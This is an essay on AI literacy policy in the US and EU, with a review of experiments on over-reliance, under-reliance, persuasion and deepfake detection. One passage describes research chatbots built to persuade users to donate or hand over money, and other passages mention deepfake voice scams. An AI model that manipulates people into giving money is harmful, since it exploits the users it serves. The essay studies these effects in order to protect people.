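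Civic life is almost absent from these efforts. Some challenge projects serve a community, and the order mentions critical thinking, but neither the order nor the framework's five content areas cover AI in elections, fake campaign videos or decisions by government agencies. OSTP had listed Question 16 under democracy. In the order, Trump hoped that pupils would become "active and responsible participants in the workforce of the future".

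There are good reasons to start with work. People who fall behind in their jobs can lose income, employers have a motive to help with training, and the Labor Department already funds job centres and colleges that can provide it. The administration also sees AI as an international contest. "America is in a race", according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a site that presents the school programmes alongside data centres and technology exports. If the goal is to win that race, it makes sense to concentrate on future workers and inventors, but the government has little reason to teach a retired person to recognise a cloned voice on the phone.

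Speed is the best argument for relying on companies. They had courses ready, they know their tools, and they can revise a lesson when a product changes. But NAIAC had asked for training not tied to a product, and companies profit when people use AI more, so they have less reason to teach people when not to use their chatbots. Partnerships like Scale AI's with a university and a school district reduce this risk if the educators control the content. Public colleges can also provide training. An NSF-funded group led by colleges in Miami, Houston and Arizona is extending its AI teaching to high schools, according to THE Journal's *NAAIC Expands AI Workforce Development Efforts to High Schools* (2026).

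Companies are moving into retraining as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are backing Raise US, a non-profit that wants to raise $1 billion to prepare workers for an economy shaped by AI (Campus Technology, *AI Giants Back Nonprofit Focused on Workforce Transition*, 2026). Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, said that America has a technology strategy but not yet a "people strategy" (quoted in Hale, *'Changing jobs no longer means financial ruin'*, 2026). Even a well-funded retraining strategy would be only for workers.

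The largest gap is in preparing adults outside school and work. Most people aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, and few will visit a job centre or enrol at a college. Anyone with a phone can take the text-message course, and Cooperative Extension already reaches rural adults, but someone who has retired is unlikely to respond to an advertisement aimed at workers.

Leaving out civic life is harder to defend. Federal law prevents the Education Department from dictating what schools teach, but the Labor Department got around this problem by making its framework voluntary, and a civic framework could be voluntary too. Although lessons about AI and elections could easily become partisan, the framework could avoid party politics by covering practical matters, such as how to find the original source of a video or ask an agency to review an automated decision.

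Some lawmakers want to restrict AI in schools before promoting it further. Langreo and Prothero report that Senators Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, have asked GAO to investigate how AI affects pupils' achievement, teachers' training and special education. Utah has banned using AI to grade students or make "essential decisions" about them. The law protects even pupils who have never had a lesson on AI, the approach Data & Society favoured in 2023.

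Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as it took effect in February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to give the staff who work with it "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They also had to consider the people on whom they would use the system, so an employer with hiring software had to think about applicants when it trained its recruiters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage such training. Even the original version was about staff, and required no training for retired people or job applicants.

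## Does teaching people about AI make them use it better?

The US Department of Labor advises workers to check AI's claims against trusted sources. This advice helps only if people follow it and still accept correct answers.

### What counts as better use

People use AI well when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call calibrated or appropriate reliance. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A lesson that only makes people warier will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and they may make more mistakes overall.

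In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives a man 100 answers, of which 80 are right. When he rejects an answer, he works out his own, and he is right half the time. Then he takes a lesson that makes him reject more answers, both right and wrong.

| Invented example | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers he accepts (of 80) | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong answers he accepts (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
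| Answers he rejects | 14 | 34 |
| Rejected questions he then gets right himself | 7 | 17 |
| Correct in the end (of 100) | 79 | 73 |

He now accepts 50% of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 70%, so a researcher who measured only over-reliance would report a success. But he ends up with six fewer correct answers, because 16 of the 20 extra answers he rejected were right. The lesson would have helped only if he could have got more than 16 of those 20 questions right, alone or by asking someone who knew, which gets harder as the chatbot gets better.

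Under-reliance is also common in practice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT for a quiz, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts. Wrong answers from following an incorrect suggestion were less common.

### Short lessons and longer courses

An Estonian experiment had much the same result as the invented example. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year high school students to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of those solutions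 were wrong.

Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% for students who got only the introduction, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% for the other group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice on about 57% of the puzzles, and the introduction-only group did so on 62.5%.

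The paper's title is too strong for a study of so few students. The results are also consistent with a real fall in over-reliance of 20 percentage points. The increase in under-reliance is better supported, and a German experiment points in a similar direction. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that gradually became less reliable. Encouraging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a page from the researchers' own centre, TRR 318.

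Practice may work better than reading a text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, they learned how chatbots work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it and revising it. Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

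Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Workshop pupils also scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The workshop did not clearly make pupils better at telling good prompts from bad ones, since they also rejected slightly more of the good ones. It seems instead to have changed what they did after rejecting a prompt. Untrained pupils scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored no lower. In the invented example, this would be like the man getting a larger share of the rejected questions right himself.

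Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker at science, their absence could explain some of the difference in scores.

Even after a much longer course, people can still be misled by bad advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others.

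Every doctor had taken the training, so this result doesn't show that it failed. Untrained doctors might have done worse. Some of the gap may also come from doctors losing good advice on three cases rather than following bad advice.

A course can also teach its own content without improving general AI literacy. Bogart and colleagues studied a US Navy robotics course whose trainees did significantly better on quizzes after each unit, but did not improve significantly on general AI literacy tests. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest gain. Still, quiz results alone don't show that a course helps people use AI better.

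### Lessons for private life

The most encouraging trial of AI education for personal life is about health. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education to watch a short animation about ChatGPT and health, see the same messages as images, or see neither. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions.

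For riskier questions, such as whether symptoms call for a doctor, the average intention score was 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 for people who saw neither. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, the three groups were almost identical (3.94, 3.90 and 3.89). People became more careful only where the risk was higher, which is what a lesson in calibrated reliance should achieve. But the lesson had taught them which questions were riskier, and Ayre and colleagues measured only what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do when they have worrying symptoms.

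The evidence on persuasion is less clear. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training by choosing the next word, imitating sample answers and learning which replies earn a reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a charity donation, another tried to get money without giving a reason, and the third recommended hotels and promoted one of them.

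The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would turn a 32% chance into about 22%. The result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and participants knew they would not pay real money. People became harder to persuade in all three situations, including the charity appeal. This could be under-reliance again, though refusing to donate isn't a mistake the way rejecting a correct answer is.

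The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but the higher ratings did not explain their resistance. In the French study, pupils' opinions of AI and of their own thinking skills were also unrelated to their scores. Both results add to the evidence against relying on self-ratings.

There is less evidence about older adults. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), older people's AI literacy scores rose after they used Litti, a chatbot that teaches about AI. The study had no comparison group, and many participants were highly educated and already comfortable with technology, so the older people who most need help may respond differently.

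### Do people who know more use AI better?

Many studies compare people who already know different amounts about AI, without teaching them anything. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments. Students who got ten fewer questions right were about half a point keener on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest this is because AI seems magical to people who don't understand how it works.

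But the link between knowing about AI and wanting to use it depended on the task. In the last study, with 1,006 people, those who knew less preferred AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while those who knew more preferred it for other tasks. People who understand AI may therefore be choosier about when to use it, not simply less willing.

None of this shows that lessons reduce AI use. A conscientious student may learn more about AI and also prefer to write her own essays. Tully and colleagues also measured how willing people were to use AI or how often they had used it, not whether they accepted its right answers and rejected its wrong ones. Their findings conflict with several education studies, cited in *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students*, that link higher AI literacy to more use. Different measures may explain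 part of the conflict, since Tully and colleagues tested people's AI literacy, whereas earlier researchers mostly relied on self-ratings.

Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge their own performance when they use ChatGPT. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, nearly everyone overestimated how well they had done, and AI-literate users did so more than novices. We therefore shouldn't assume that knowledge brings good judgement, but the finding doesn't show that lessons make people overconfident, because confident people may be more drawn to AI. By contrast, in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants on average underestimated their scores on a six-question test, with or without an AI assistant.

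The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings by suggesting that AI literacy adjusts people's trust to what a system can do, rather than simply raising it. In research it covers, novices tend to reject AI, moderately literate people have the best-calibrated trust, and the heaviest users may rely on it too much. This explanation is plausible, but only experiments can show whether lessons move people towards the middle group.

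### Political messages and fake images

For civic life, the best-tested measure is labelling AI-written messages, which requires no teaching. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans saw an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

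The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points), and the results make it unlikely that the label had an effect of more than about two points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so the messages persuaded them even though they knew where they came from.

That may be reasonable, because Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and an argument is no less sound when an AI writes it. A label would be more useful if it helped people resist false messages in particular, which this experiment did not test.

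Warning people in advance can lower their trust in AI-generated information more than a disclaimer does. In an experiment with about 600 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that the warning lowered trust in such information generally, whereas a disclaimer had no significant effect. Lower trust protects people from false claims but could also lead them to dismiss accurate ones.

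Lessons on fake images seem to avoid this problem. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans:

- a text on common errors in AI-generated images
- the same text with example images
- a game about spotting the errors
- practice with feedback but no tips
- an explanation of how AI generates images

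The lessons improved people's ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them doubt real ones, whereas some earlier lessons had made people more suspicious of both real and fake images. But participants knew that some of the images were fake and had to judge each one, which few people do as they scroll through a news feed. Tips about odd lighting or anatomy will also become less useful as image generators improve.

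Lessons are less certain to help against AI-written political messages. The tutorial from Fan and colleagues made chatbots less persuasive, but those chatbots asked for money or recommended hotels, and people may respond differently to arguments about a policy or a candidate.

### Checking a system that knows more than you

One objection to teaching people to check AI's answers is that they can't judge answers that go beyond their own knowledge. Even experts struggle to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build trust, so the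 fall may be smaller in ordinary practice. But a patient at home would have much less expertise and evidence for checking an answer than these specialists, who could examine the mammograms themselves.

Wanting to be right doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered 27% of questions correctly alone but only 9% with an AI that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with the AI to only 16%.

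The objection is right about many medical, legal and technical answers, but laypeople can still make some checks without matching the AI's knowledge.

**Comparing the answer with the question.** In one of the Estonian puzzles, four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's solution made one of them 6. In another, its solution gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams. Students could have caught both errors by reading closely, but more than half accepted each solution. Those who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones. Lessons therefore have to show people what to look for, not just tell them to slow down.

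To find a source, a reader can open the page a chatbot cites or run a reverse image search to see where a picture first appeared. Geissler and colleagues point out that such methods can work but take time and effort for every image, so people will probably save them for things that matter.

*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94. Many already contacted a trusted relative directly when a message seemed suspicious, and said they would do the same if a scammer imitated a family member's voice. This works however good the imitation is, but only if the person becomes suspicious. A fixed habit, such as ringing back after any call about money, would not depend on suspicion.

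**Deciding whether to ask a chatbot.** The Australian health lessons taught people to recognise questions they should take to a professional. People can learn this even if they can't judge a chatbot's answers, although the advice will need updating as chatbots improve.

These checks still miss a wrong answer that sounds plausible and has no source if there is nobody else to ask. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help.

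### Who should be responsible?

Another objection is that AI literacy makes individuals responsible for problems that developers, employers and governments should solve. In April, Michigan Public (2026) quoted McFerran, a critic of the Labor Department's text-message course, who said it was "misleading at best" to tell trainees that the big danger is failing to check facts. She said workers worry more that they are training their own replacements, or that employers will demand unrealistic productivity. Checking a chatbot's answers addresses neither concern. Stockton replied for the department that it was talking to unions and others about programmes that would benefit workers as well as businesses.

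Training may not bring economic security either. *(404) Job Not Found*, a Data & Society policy brief (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026), says that many workers take AI courses to "get a foot in the door" but find only short-term, low-wage and unsteady work. Data & Society argued in 2023 for legal protections alongside education.

The usual argument for teaching people about AI is that rules can't cover every private use. A hospital can require a second doctor to confirm a diagnosis, but nobody supervises a father who asks a chatbot about his child's rash. A law that stopped chatbots from answering such questions would also block a lot of good advice. The argument is strong, but developers still have a responsibility, because their design choices affect every private conversation.

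Better design can help people who have had no lessons about AI. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made decisions with advice from AIs that differed in how well their stated confidence predicted whether the advice was right. With an AI that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence was uninformative, people reached 67% accuracy. When its confidence was an almost perfect guide, they reached 78%. They did equally well with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence was just as informative. A chatbot that reliably signals when it is unsure can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that doesn't. However, only about 22 people used each version, and real chatbots may never signal their uncertainty so well.

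Changing the design of an AI assistant also has limits. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that feedback built into an assistant made people rely on it less for their thinking, but did not make them significantly better at predicting their own test scores.

Disclosure is most useful when an institution uses AI to make a decision about someone. The labels on political messages changed few minds, but a notice that software ranked a job application is meant to alert the applicant to something she can question. She also needs someone to review the decision, which only the employer or the law can provide.
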